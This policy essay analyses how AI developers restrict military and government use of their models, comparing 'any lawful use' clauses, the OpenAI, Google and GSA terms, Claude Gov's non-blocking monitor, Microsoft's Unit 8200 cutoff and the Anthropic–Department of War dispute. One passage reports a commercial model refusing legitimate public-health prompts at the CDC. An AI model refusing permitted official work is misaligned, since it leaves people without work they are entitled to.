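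The restrictions were still in place when executions nearly doubled in 2025. Death Penalty Information Center (2025) attributed the increase to Florida, where Governor Ron DeSantis scheduled a record number of executions. Florida carried out 19 executions in 2025, up from one in 2024, while the total for all other jurisdictions rose only from 24 to 28. In 2017, Florida had replaced midazolam with another anaesthetic, etomidate, over the objections of the company that developed etomidate.

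President Trump also encouraged the states, ordering the attorney general in January 2025 to help them get enough execution drugs. Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026) quoted the Death Penalty Information Center's director as blaming political pressure from the administration for the rise in executions. Public support for the death penalty was falling, though, and had reached 49 per cent in Gallup's poll by November 2026, according to *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026). The article's figures imply about 39 executions in 2026 up to November 20. Florida carried out 20 of them (Death Penalty Information Center, *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year*, 2026).

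The supply limits probably account for a substantial part of the fall in executions after 2010, though nobody can fully separate their effect from that of the litigation and botched executions they helped cause. The limits made executions slower and more expensive, which mattered most in states whose officials were not very determined to carry them out. In Florida, Texas and Alabama, where officials were determined, the limits changed the method of execution more than the number.

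### What carries over to AI models

Execution drugs are used up or expire, so states have to keep buying them and manufacturers get repeated chances to refuse. Governor Mike Braun disclosed in 2025 that Indiana had spent more than $1 million on pentobarbital, about half of it on doses that expired unused. An AI model does not run out, so once a customer has its own copy, the developer can withhold only updates and support. A model that the developer hosts is more like a drug, because the customer depends on continued supply.

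Refusing also cost the drug companies little. Executions use tiny quantities of drugs, so Pfizer gave up almost no sales, and it avoided publicity that might have hurt its much larger business with hospitals. An AI company that refuses a defence ministry, by contrast, may lose a major customer. State prison departments also had no law like the Defense Production Act to compel an unwilling manufacturer to supply them.

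An AI developer is better placed than a drug manufacturer in one respect. A pharmacy can make pentobarbital, an old drug, from raw ingredients, but very few organisations can build a leading AI model. A government that loses access to one cannot commission a copy from a small firm whose name it keeps secret. It would have to use another large developer's model or one whose weights are already public.

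## Who decides what the words of an AI contract mean

"Domestic surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" have no settled meaning, so when a contract restricts them, somebody has to decide whether a particular use counts. Most of the terms that AI developers accepted from the US military in 2026 leave that decision to the military. A drug maker that bans the use of its products in executions does not have this problem, because nobody disputes what an execution is.

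### From a ban to a list of exceptions

AI developers loosened their rules on military work well before the Department of War demanded it. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, saying that some national security work fitted its mission. It kept a ban on using its service to develop weapons or harm people. The old rule was easy to apply because a military customer is usually recognisable, whereas the new one required a judgement about each task, such as whether summarising reports on a possible target amounts to using a weapon.

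Anthropic kept its general policy, but in June 2024 it announced exceptions for some government agencies, and it chose both the agencies and the exceptions. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, but not for domestic surveillance, weapons, censorship, disinformation or malicious cyber operations.

Meta's terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited military use and espionage. In November 2024 Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, days after reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version without permission. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge to stay out of weapons and surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

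That year the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. By then the developers had largely accepted military customers and differed mainly over a few remaining exceptions.

### The January 2026 memo

Pete Hegseth ordered his under secretary for acquisition to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days, a deadline that passed on July 8. The order is part of one sentence in a six-page strategy memo dated January 9 (Department of War, 2026). He did not define "lawful" or name anyone to settle disagreements about its meaning. Defense One (2026) interpreted the order to mean that a use of AI need only meet the same legal standard the department applies to force in general.

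In the same memo, Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". He also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. A supplier whose contract prohibits only what department policy prohibits is therefore relying on rules that the department has already decided to revise.

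Hegseth's demand has a practical rationale. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and systems built with interchangeable components. Checking each task against a different company's list of prohibited uses would be awkward for a department that switches suppliers this quickly. But a common standard also leaves the department with more to check itself. In *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the memo, Tillipman argues that "any lawful use" language shifts risk management to the government just as retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking its procurement staff.

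### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) published the first draft of its clause on March 6, 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies" and overridden any conflicting usage policy.

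The draft's ban on refusals did not require a supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier would probably have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but it could have kept the refusals the model had learned in training. GSA also did not define "discretionary", so a supplier might have argued that a refusal based on legal advice fell outside the ban.

After contractors objected, GSA removed both provisions in a revised draft on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The new licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work defined" in the contract or order (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). A usage policy would conflict with the March licence whenever it prohibited something legal, but with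 the June licence only if it blocked work the agency had ordered.

GSA issued the final clause in late September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to use it from October 19, and that a public comment period will follow at a date GSA has not announced. The government can suspend its use of a model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that the clause still takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service.

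Some of the final wording is open to interpretation too. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and suppliers must make reasonable efforts to prioritise "objectivity". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much better than the drafts, but warned that an official could still use it to pressure a supplier.

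### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic was willing to accept a broad licence with two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had been the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where the military used them for work such as intelligence analysis. According to Tillipman, the company said its contracts with the department had never included either use.

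These exceptions would have barred both uses even if every government lawyer considered them legal. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Sean Parnell, the department's chief spokesman, replied that it had no interest in either use but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". He called this a common-sense request that would keep Anthropic from endangering military operations.

If Parnell was right about the department's intentions, the exceptions would not have stopped anything it planned to do, but they could still have caused trouble in borderline cases. If a commander assigns a drone to an area and the drone selects a target there, someone has to decide whether the drone is "fully autonomous". The department did not want a supplier making that decision during an operation. Anthropic had little reason to accept a promise that the department alone would interpret. It said that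 the department's last proposed wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use, according to Fortune (2026).

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI published parts of its agreement on February 28 and added to them on March 2. The terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) allow the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes". Several further sentences cover weapons and surveillance, and their effect depends on a few qualifying phrases.

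Under OpenAI's clause on weapons, the system will not independently direct an autonomous weapon "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The prohibition therefore applies only where human control is already required, and Congress has set no general rule. The department's main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A department lawyer could argue that a commander exercises this judgement when launching the weapon, or even that the directive requires human judgement but not human control. On either argument, OpenAI's clause would allow a weapon to choose its own targets after launch.

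The February rule on surveillance had similar gaps. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The authorities were the Fourth Amendment, several intelligence statutes and orders, and the department's directives. Almost any internal procedure could count as a constraint, and officials could argue that information sold to the public is not private.

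After public criticism, OpenAI and the department agreed on stronger wording. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence states that the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through personal information it buys commercially.

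"Consistent with applicable laws" may introduce a complete ban on using the system for domestic surveillance, with the statutes there as support, or it may limit the ban to surveillance that those laws prohibit. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favours the second reading, because OpenAI defined its limits by reference to laws and policies that the department itself interprets.

OpenAI's best argument rests on the sentence about purchased data. Officials have long treated buying such data as legal, so the parties had little reason to mention it if they meant to ban only surveillance that was already illegal. The department could answer that a sentence added "for the avoidance of doubt" explains a limit without extending it. On a plain reading, OpenAI's interpretation seems more natural, but the published extracts are not enough to settle the matter.

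The word "intentionally" creates a different problem. Tillipman warns that, unless the full contract defines domestic surveillance, the parties could disagree about a search that is aimed at something else but also produces information about Americans. Compliance would then depend on how an official described the search's purpose, even if the output was the same.

One can reasonably argue that the government should interpret such terms, because its officials must act on the law every day and answer to courts and Congress, while a company's lawyers answer to the company. The arrangement also removes the risk that a supplier will switch off the model mid-operation, which Tillipman says is why the department accepted it. Its weakness is that if officials misread a term, outside correction comes late.

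### Whether the contract fixes today's law

OpenAI says later changes to the law or department policy will not loosen its terms, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". This would protect the terms from Hegseth's plan to revise the department's guidance.

Washington Technology found one piece of published text that supports the claim that the contract freezes the rules. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. It cites the surveillance laws without dates, except for the years in which Congress passed some of them, and the phrase "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires" has no date either. A clear freeze would normally refer to the rules "as in effect on" a particular day, and OpenAI has published no such wording.

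Even a complete freeze would preserve only the text of the rules. In 2002 the Justice Department interpreted the ban on torture much more narrowly, although Congress hadn't changed a word of the statute. Officials could reinterpret a frozen surveillance law in the same way. A freeze would also leave in place whatever the law already allows.

### What Google accepted

In April 2026, Google extended its $200 million Pentagon contract to classified networks, allowing use for "any lawful government purpose". The Information reported the terms, and eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) quotes its reporting. The parties agree that the government "should not" use the system to conduct mass surveillance at home, or to run autonomous weapons or choose their targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control".

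The Next Web regards this wording as advisory. That is probably right, since contracts usually impose duties with "shall" or "will", although a supplier could point out that both parties agreed to the sentence. The last phrase is also ambiguous. If it applies to surveillance as well as weapons, mass surveillance of Americans is acceptable as long as a human supervises it appropriately, and the contract apparently does not define "appropriate".

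Google's agreement also gives the company no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google could still complain that a use was unlawful, but if it objects to a lawful use, it can do little more than remind the department of what they agreed. It must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring it runs around the model.

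### Why the type of contract matters

The same restriction gives a supplier different rights in different contracts. In an ordinary commercial purchase, the supplier's usage policy applies by default. Many agencies also get AI, such as Microsoft Copilot, as an addition to software they already license, and would have to reopen the whole licence to change the AI terms. An agency that orders through GSA's catalogue of standing contracts takes the terms GSA negotiated and generally cannot override a usage policy in them. Washington Technology explains that agencies have more freedom in a fully negotiated procurement but often avoid it because it is slow.

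The Defense Department's 2025 deals with the four developers were Other Transaction agreements. Congress allows these for research, prototypes and some production, outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs most federal purchasing. Almost everything in them is negotiable, so a supplier can include restrictions that an ordinary contract would not contain, and the department can obtain rights that an ordinary commercial customer would not get. OpenAI has not disclosed which type of contract it signed for classified work.

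In a dispute under an ordinary contract, the supplier files a claim with the agency's own contracting officer and can appeal that officer's decision to a board or a federal court. The Contract Disputes Act guarantees this procedure. The Act does not cover Other Transaction agreements, so under those agreements a supplier has only the procedure it negotiated. The parties may choose to copy the Act's rules into their agreement.

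Some models reach the military through an integrator, a contractor that builds other companies' products into its own system. Claude reached classified networks partly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for military planning and targeting. The integrator has the contract with the government, and the developer may have only a commercial agreement with the integrator. The developer's restriction then works much like the drug companies' controls on their distributors. It binds the integrator, but it binds the department only if the department made the same promise to the integrator. A separate agreement between the developer and the department may not cover that use.

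### Why remedies come after the use

A supplier who discovers a breach can demand that it stop, claim compensation or end the contract. Each of these takes time, but a model can complete a prohibited task in seconds. Before ending the contract, the supplier may also have to give notice and let the department correct the problem. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but it has not published the details on notice and correction.

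Damages are a poor remedy for this kind of breach. They cover the supplier's financial loss, and a company loses hardly any money when a customer runs a forbidden search. The harm falls on the people in the search results, who are not parties to the contract. Alvogen stopped Nevada from using its drug in 2018 because the state had announced the date of the execution and the company reached a judge a few hours before it. A supplier gets no such notice before a customer runs a search on a classified network.

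Termination also withdraws the product from everyone, including staff who use it for harmless work. A supplier may hesitate to terminate over a single disputed search, especially if it might lose the argument about what the contract meant.

### One request under each set of terms

Suppose the department has bought a file of phone locations from a data broker. Phone apps collect this data, and brokers often sell it without names. An analyst at a military command asks a model to identify each phone's owner by comparing its location at night with address records. The analyst then wants a list of the people in the United States who regularly visit a particular building.

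The law is unsettled on whether the government needs a warrant to buy Americans' location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required a warrant before the government could obtain a phone's detailed location history from the phone company. The Court did not rule on data that the government buys on the open market. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant for such purchases. Anthropic cited the government's ability to buy records of Americans' movements as one reason a promise to obey the law was not enough.

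The table applies each set of terms to the analyst's request. The GSA rows assume that the analyst works for a civilian agency.

| Terms | Forbidden | Arguable | Who decides at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Any lawful use" with no exceptions | Only what the law already forbids | Whether the Fourth Amendment covers purchased data | The department |
| Anthropic's proposed exception | Identifying phone users across a large part of the population | How many people make surveillance "mass" | Anthropic, if it can see the use |
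| OpenAI, February 28 | Nothing beyond the cited laws, on the department's likely interpretation | Whether purchased data is "private" and the monitoring "unconstrained" | The department |
| OpenAI, with the March 2 additions | Deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data, on the more natural interpretation | Whether the tracking was deliberate, and whether "applicable laws" narrows the ban | The department, unless OpenAI's safety stack blocks the request |
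| Google, April | Nothing clearly, beyond existing law | Whether "should not" is binding, and whether the analyst provides enough "human oversight" | The department; Google has no veto over lawful decisions |
| GSA's March draft | Only what the law already forbids | Which of the supplier's policies are "discretionary" | The agency |
| GSA's June revision | Work outside the contract or order | How broadly to interpret the ordered work | The agency's contracting officer |

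The results depend on the details of the request. If the analyst wanted to follow one American activist, Anthropic's exception would probably not apply, because tracking one person is not mass surveillance. OpenAI's March wording would apply, since it does not contain the word "mass". On this point OpenAI got the broader written restriction, although Anthropic had asked for more control over how to apply its own.

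Now suppose the analyst is looking for a foreign intelligence officer thought to visit the building. The model identifies the officer and 300 Americans. The department could say it was not deliberately tracking the Americans, and that their names were a by-product of lawful counter-intelligence. OpenAI could reply that the analyst had asked for a list of everyone who visited and must have known most of them would be Americans. Anthropic would have difficulty here too, because it supported lawful counter-intelligence and 300 people may not be enough to count as "mass".

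Where the analyst works also matters. OpenAI says the department agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, so an analyst at one of those agencies could not make the request under the current agreement. But the published wording does not clearly exclude an intelligence analyst on the staff of a regional military command, who might make the same request for the same purpose.

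If OpenAI found out about the list and objected, the department could keep acting on its own interpretation while the two sides argued. OpenAI might win the dispute or end the agreement, but the analyst would already have the names. If an analyst got a model through an integrator, the developer might first have to ask the integrator to act against its own customer.

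## What the supplier can see and stop

A supplier that hears about a forbidden use afterwards can complain or end the contract. To prevent the use, it needs a technical way to recognise and block the request. Whether it has one depends largely on who runs the computers that hold the model.

### Where a developer can enforce a restriction

A developer can start by training the model to decline certain requests. The refusals are built into the weights, so they still work when the model runs on a network the developer cannot reach. But the model mostly has only the text of the request to judge by. It cannot check whether the person asking has legal authority, or whether a harmless-looking task is one of thousands that together amount to mass surveillance, so it will sometimes refuse legitimate work and sometimes help with forbidden work.

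A filter, or classifier, is separate software that scores each request or answer and can block those that look forbidden. The developer can update it without retraining the model, but it protects only systems where someone has installed it and left it on.

Usage logs record who asked for what, and when. The supplier can use them to find patterns that no single request would show, and they would be important evidence in a dispute over a breach, but they don't stop anything by themselves.

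A company that hosts the model can also close all or part of the customer's account, and it can place its own staff alongside the customer. Staff can ask what a task is for, which a filter can't do. But if the work is classified, they may not be free to tell their managers what they learn.

A developer that hosts its own model can use all of these methods. When the customer runs the model, the developer can count only on the model's training, because the customer controls any filters and logs.

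### What remained on Claude Gov

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for US national security users, is the best documented example. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War describes it in detail. The description relies mainly on Anthropic's own statements, which the government had the chance to rebut but did not.

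The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the real-time safeguards are much weaker. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. The court therefore called the military's usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic "is incapable of enforcing" by technical means.

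Anthropic cannot tighten the restriction later either. A deployed model is static, and the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. To add a refusal, Anthropic would have to train a new model, and the department would have to approve it. Before approval, the department and outside cloud companies test each new model on prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

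An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, shows why an official user might want fewer safeguards. In 2025 the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A public health agency can have good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from an anonymous customer. Anthropic worked with the government and its partner companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in the lawsuit, but the district court found no sign that the agency blamed the problem on malice or negligence by Anthropic, or was unhappy with the fix. The incident is poor evidence of sabotage but better evidence for the department's practical complaint, because a safeguard built for the general public got in the way of official work.

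A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product can still ask. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the department that the company had no objection to it. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for considering Anthropic a risk. If a customer can penalise a supplier for asking, a supplier without logs loses one of its few remaining checks.

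### The Minab strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, in which Claude and other AI tools help generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, saying "We don't know exactly how these models were used" (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026). He said he thought the military had obeyed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision.

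The Next Web objected that a company cannot know whether the military obeyed a principle if it does not know how the military used the model. This is mostly right, although the two statements do not quite contradict each other. Anthropic's restriction covers weapons that act without human involvement, so if an officer approved the strike, the use was within the policy whatever Claude contributed. Amodei may have been relying on what he knew of the military's usual procedures, but he would still have had to trust the military's word.

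Even proof that an officer approved the strike would not show how carefully the officer checked the target. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced technology, warned that such speed could reduce human approval to a "rubber stamp". To judge whether that had happened, Anthropic would need to know what Claude recommended and what the reviewers did with the recommendation, but it has no access to either.

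### OpenAI's cloud and Google's adjustable filters

OpenAI says its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's because of how it delivers the model. It provides the model only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices (computers in the field, such as those inside a drone). It runs the safety stack itself and can update the classifiers, which it says lets it "independently verify" that the department is keeping to the limits. Engineers with security clearances work with the department, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI criticised other developers for reducing their safeguards in national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. The court's later findings about Claude Gov largely fit that description.

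If OpenAI's account is accurate, it has far more control than Anthropic had, but outsiders cannot check how the arrangement works on a classified network. The safeguards also have limits. A classifier may detect a request to track someone without identifying whether that person is an American or what legal authority the analyst has. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask the analyst, but might be unable to share the answer with the executives who decide whether to end the contract.

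OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would need a model on an edge device. The argument is plausible for a drone that must keep working after it loses its connection, but weaker for software in a data centre that selects targets for weapons elsewhere. Protection against that use would have to come from the filters, the staff and the contract.

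eWeek reported that Google must adjust its filters on request. This duty gives its military customer more influence over the safeguards. Google may have some say in how it makes a change, but it could hardly use a filter to enforce a limit that the department had asked it to remove. Staff who opposed the agreement feared that Google would be unable to monitor its AI in a classified environment.

The table compares the three arrangements, using the court's findings on Claude Gov, OpenAI's own description of its service, and the press reports on Google.

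| Means of enforcement | Claude Gov | OpenAI, classified cloud | Google, classified networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Stays in the model | OpenAI supplies only models with safety training | Unknown |
| Filters | The monitor scores prompts but cannot block them | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help adjust them on request |
| Logs | Anthropic sees neither prompts nor scores | OpenAI says it can verify compliance, but the records it sees are not public | Unknown |
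| Cut-off | Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model | Probably possible, since access is through the cloud | Google has no veto over lawful decisions |
| Staff | Anthropic answers the department's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and safety researchers | Unknown |

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft has cut off a military customer, although it sold cloud storage and AI services rather than a model of its own. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that its first investigation had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. But Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or see into the ministry's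 government cloud, which other companies supplied.

In a joint investigation published on August 6, the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarises the reporting. Intelligence sources said the unit had turned to Microsoft because its own systems could not hold the calls of an entire population. The Azure system was reportedly designed to let the unit analyse millions of calls a day. According to leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, although The Decoder notes that it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

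Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from a technical consultancy, to conduct a second review. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that the investigators had examined only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. They had not opened the ministry's files, because the company promises customers not to do so in this kind of investigation.

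The records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. This supported parts of the Guardian's report, but storage figures alone could not show that the files were recordings of phone calls. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access". The first review had also relied on staff and documents but missed the problem. The second probably found it because it had specific allegations to check.

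Microsoft could stop a use once it knew about it, but it needed a leak to learn enough. Hospitals and banks, as well as armies, value a cloud company's promise not to read their files, so the company cannot abandon that promise lightly. An AI developer that hosts a model has a somewhat better option, because an automated filter can check prompts without an employee reading them. A customer with secret work may still refuse to let the developer see the filter's results.

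Microsoft cancelled only particular subscriptions and kept its other business with Israel, including cybersecurity work, so a company that hosts a product can act on a breach without ending the whole relationship. But the effect on the surveillance may have been small. Military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the decision, backed up its data and suffered no operational damage. The officials had reason to play down the loss, but nothing Microsoft announced would have stopped the unit from analysing the calls on another system.

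In December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks worked, according to The National (2026). The company still announced changes when it finished its review in June 2026. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry into Israel’s use* (2026) reported that the changes included tougher checks before signing contracts and clearer guidance for staff. According to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*, Microsoft will also review periodically whether customers are keeping to its acceptable use policy, especially in high-risk conflict zones, and instruct employees on how to handle security clearance requirements. With regular reviews, Microsoft would not need to wait for a newspaper report before looking, but it would see no more than before unless it also changed what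 its investigators may inspect.

### The Project Nimbus terms

Berger warned that if companies began cutting off security agencies, the agencies might avoid private suppliers, particularly foreign ones. Israel had already taken precautions in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military.

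Google knew before it won the contract that it would have little control over how Israel used its services. The Intercept (2025) obtained an internal report warning that the company would have "very limited visibility" into that use. Google would not be allowed to restrict the kinds of services and information that the government, including the defence ministry and the security agency Shin Bet, moved to the cloud. The government could use the services for anything that did not violate the law applicable to it, and Israeli courts would have exclusive jurisdiction.

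The terms resemble the "any lawful use" clauses in US military contracts, but they also limit the supplier's ability to leave. According to a later Google report, Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". When reporters asked whether the company could ever terminate the service, a lawyer at the Israeli finance ministry replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." Microsoft's response to Unit 8200 would be very hard to repeat under such terms.

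Google maintains that Israeli ministries must follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. This appears to conflict with the Israeli contract documents described in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). According to a government overview, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply to the cloud services. A separate document on third-party software in the Nimbus marketplace rules out restrictions "of any kind", including rules on permitted use. The adjusted terms are confidential, so they may preserve some of Google's usual limits. But before the bid, a Google lawyer warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable and that Israel could change it unilaterally.

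Google created a team of Israeli employees with security clearances to receive information that Israel would not allow them to share with the company. If one of them learned of a breach, Google might never find out. The Jerusalem Post reported, citing leaked documents seen by the Guardian, that the contract also requires Google and Amazon to signal Israel secretly when they hand data to a foreign government. They do this by sending the finance ministry a payment whose amount identifies the country.

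Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to assess the project, had recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Google could have applied such a restriction before signing, without inspecting anything afterwards. The Intercept reported in 2022 that the full range of Google's cloud AI tools was available to Israeli government customers, including the defence ministry.

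EFF, the digital rights group, wants Google and Amazon to suspend services where there is a credible risk of serious harm, even without proof of misuse. It argues that waiting for a leak, as Microsoft did, means waiting until the harm is done. But a supplier that acts on risk alone will sometimes cut off lawful work, and the Nimbus terms seem to leave Google and Amazon little right to suspend services on that basis.

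### The fear of a shutdown during an operation

The US military has a similar reason to worry about suppliers with too much control. In a March 2026 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change how it behaved during an operation. A unit that relies on a model for planning may not be able to replace it quickly, and soldiers could die as a result.

Michael also objected to an exception that Anthropic had offered. He said the company's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of their two limits. The exception would have made the restriction more flexible, but a commander would have had to wait for a private company's answer during an emergency.

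Anthropic replied that it had no switch to turn Claude off and could not reach the model after handing it to the department or a contractor. According to the district court, the government eventually backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. The district court rejected that argument, but the appeals court that upheld the designation in September gave more weight to the danger of models failing unexpectedly.

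Anthropic's reply addresses the fear of a deliberate shutdown, but it also shows how weak the restriction was, because the company had no way to interrupt any operation, lawful or forbidden.

OpenAI's cloud service seems to give it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had, and the department accepted the service anyway. The department may care less about what a supplier can technically do than about whether the supplier has agreed to all lawful uses. That would be reasonable, since a supplier that accepts the department's interpretation of the law has fewer reasons to intervene.

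A model trained to refuse some requests can disrupt an operation even if no one at the company intervenes. Testing the model on realistic tasks reduces this risk, because commanders can learn in advance where it is unreliable. But tests cannot cover every situation in a war, so some risk remains even when the supplier has no access to the deployed model.

Giving notice before a deliberate withdrawal would protect soldiers who depend on the service, but it would also give a customer who has broken the rules time to move the work elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier. In the Israeli case, Microsoft withdrew seven weeks after the Guardian's report, and the military said its operations had not suffered. The delay also gave Unit 8200 time to save the data it had collected.

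## What a state can do to a supplier that refuses: Anthropic and the Department of War

By early 2026 the Department of War wanted Claude without Anthropic's two remaining limits. When the company refused, President Trump and Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and military contractors to stop dealing with it. Hegseth also declared it a supply chain risk under two laws. These measures went much further than buying another model, which the department could have done instead. A federal judge in California struck down one of the supply chain risk designations, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

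### From the agreement to the ultimatum

Military and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and the Department of War vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, according to the August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

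Anthropic's terms for the military always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They allowed some uses that were forbidden to its ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. The district court found that the department's records contained no concern about supply chain risk until the last week of the dispute.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two bans. From December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet reliably run a weapon without human involvement, and that surveillance using Claude might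 collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also thought AI allowed new kinds of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen.

The emails stayed polite, but the dispute became public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons in democracies. Newspapers reported on the negotiations, and Hegseth said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

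Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

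Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

### The President's directive and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, shortly before the deadline, Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Department of War would have six months to phase it out. He warned that Anthropic would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time.

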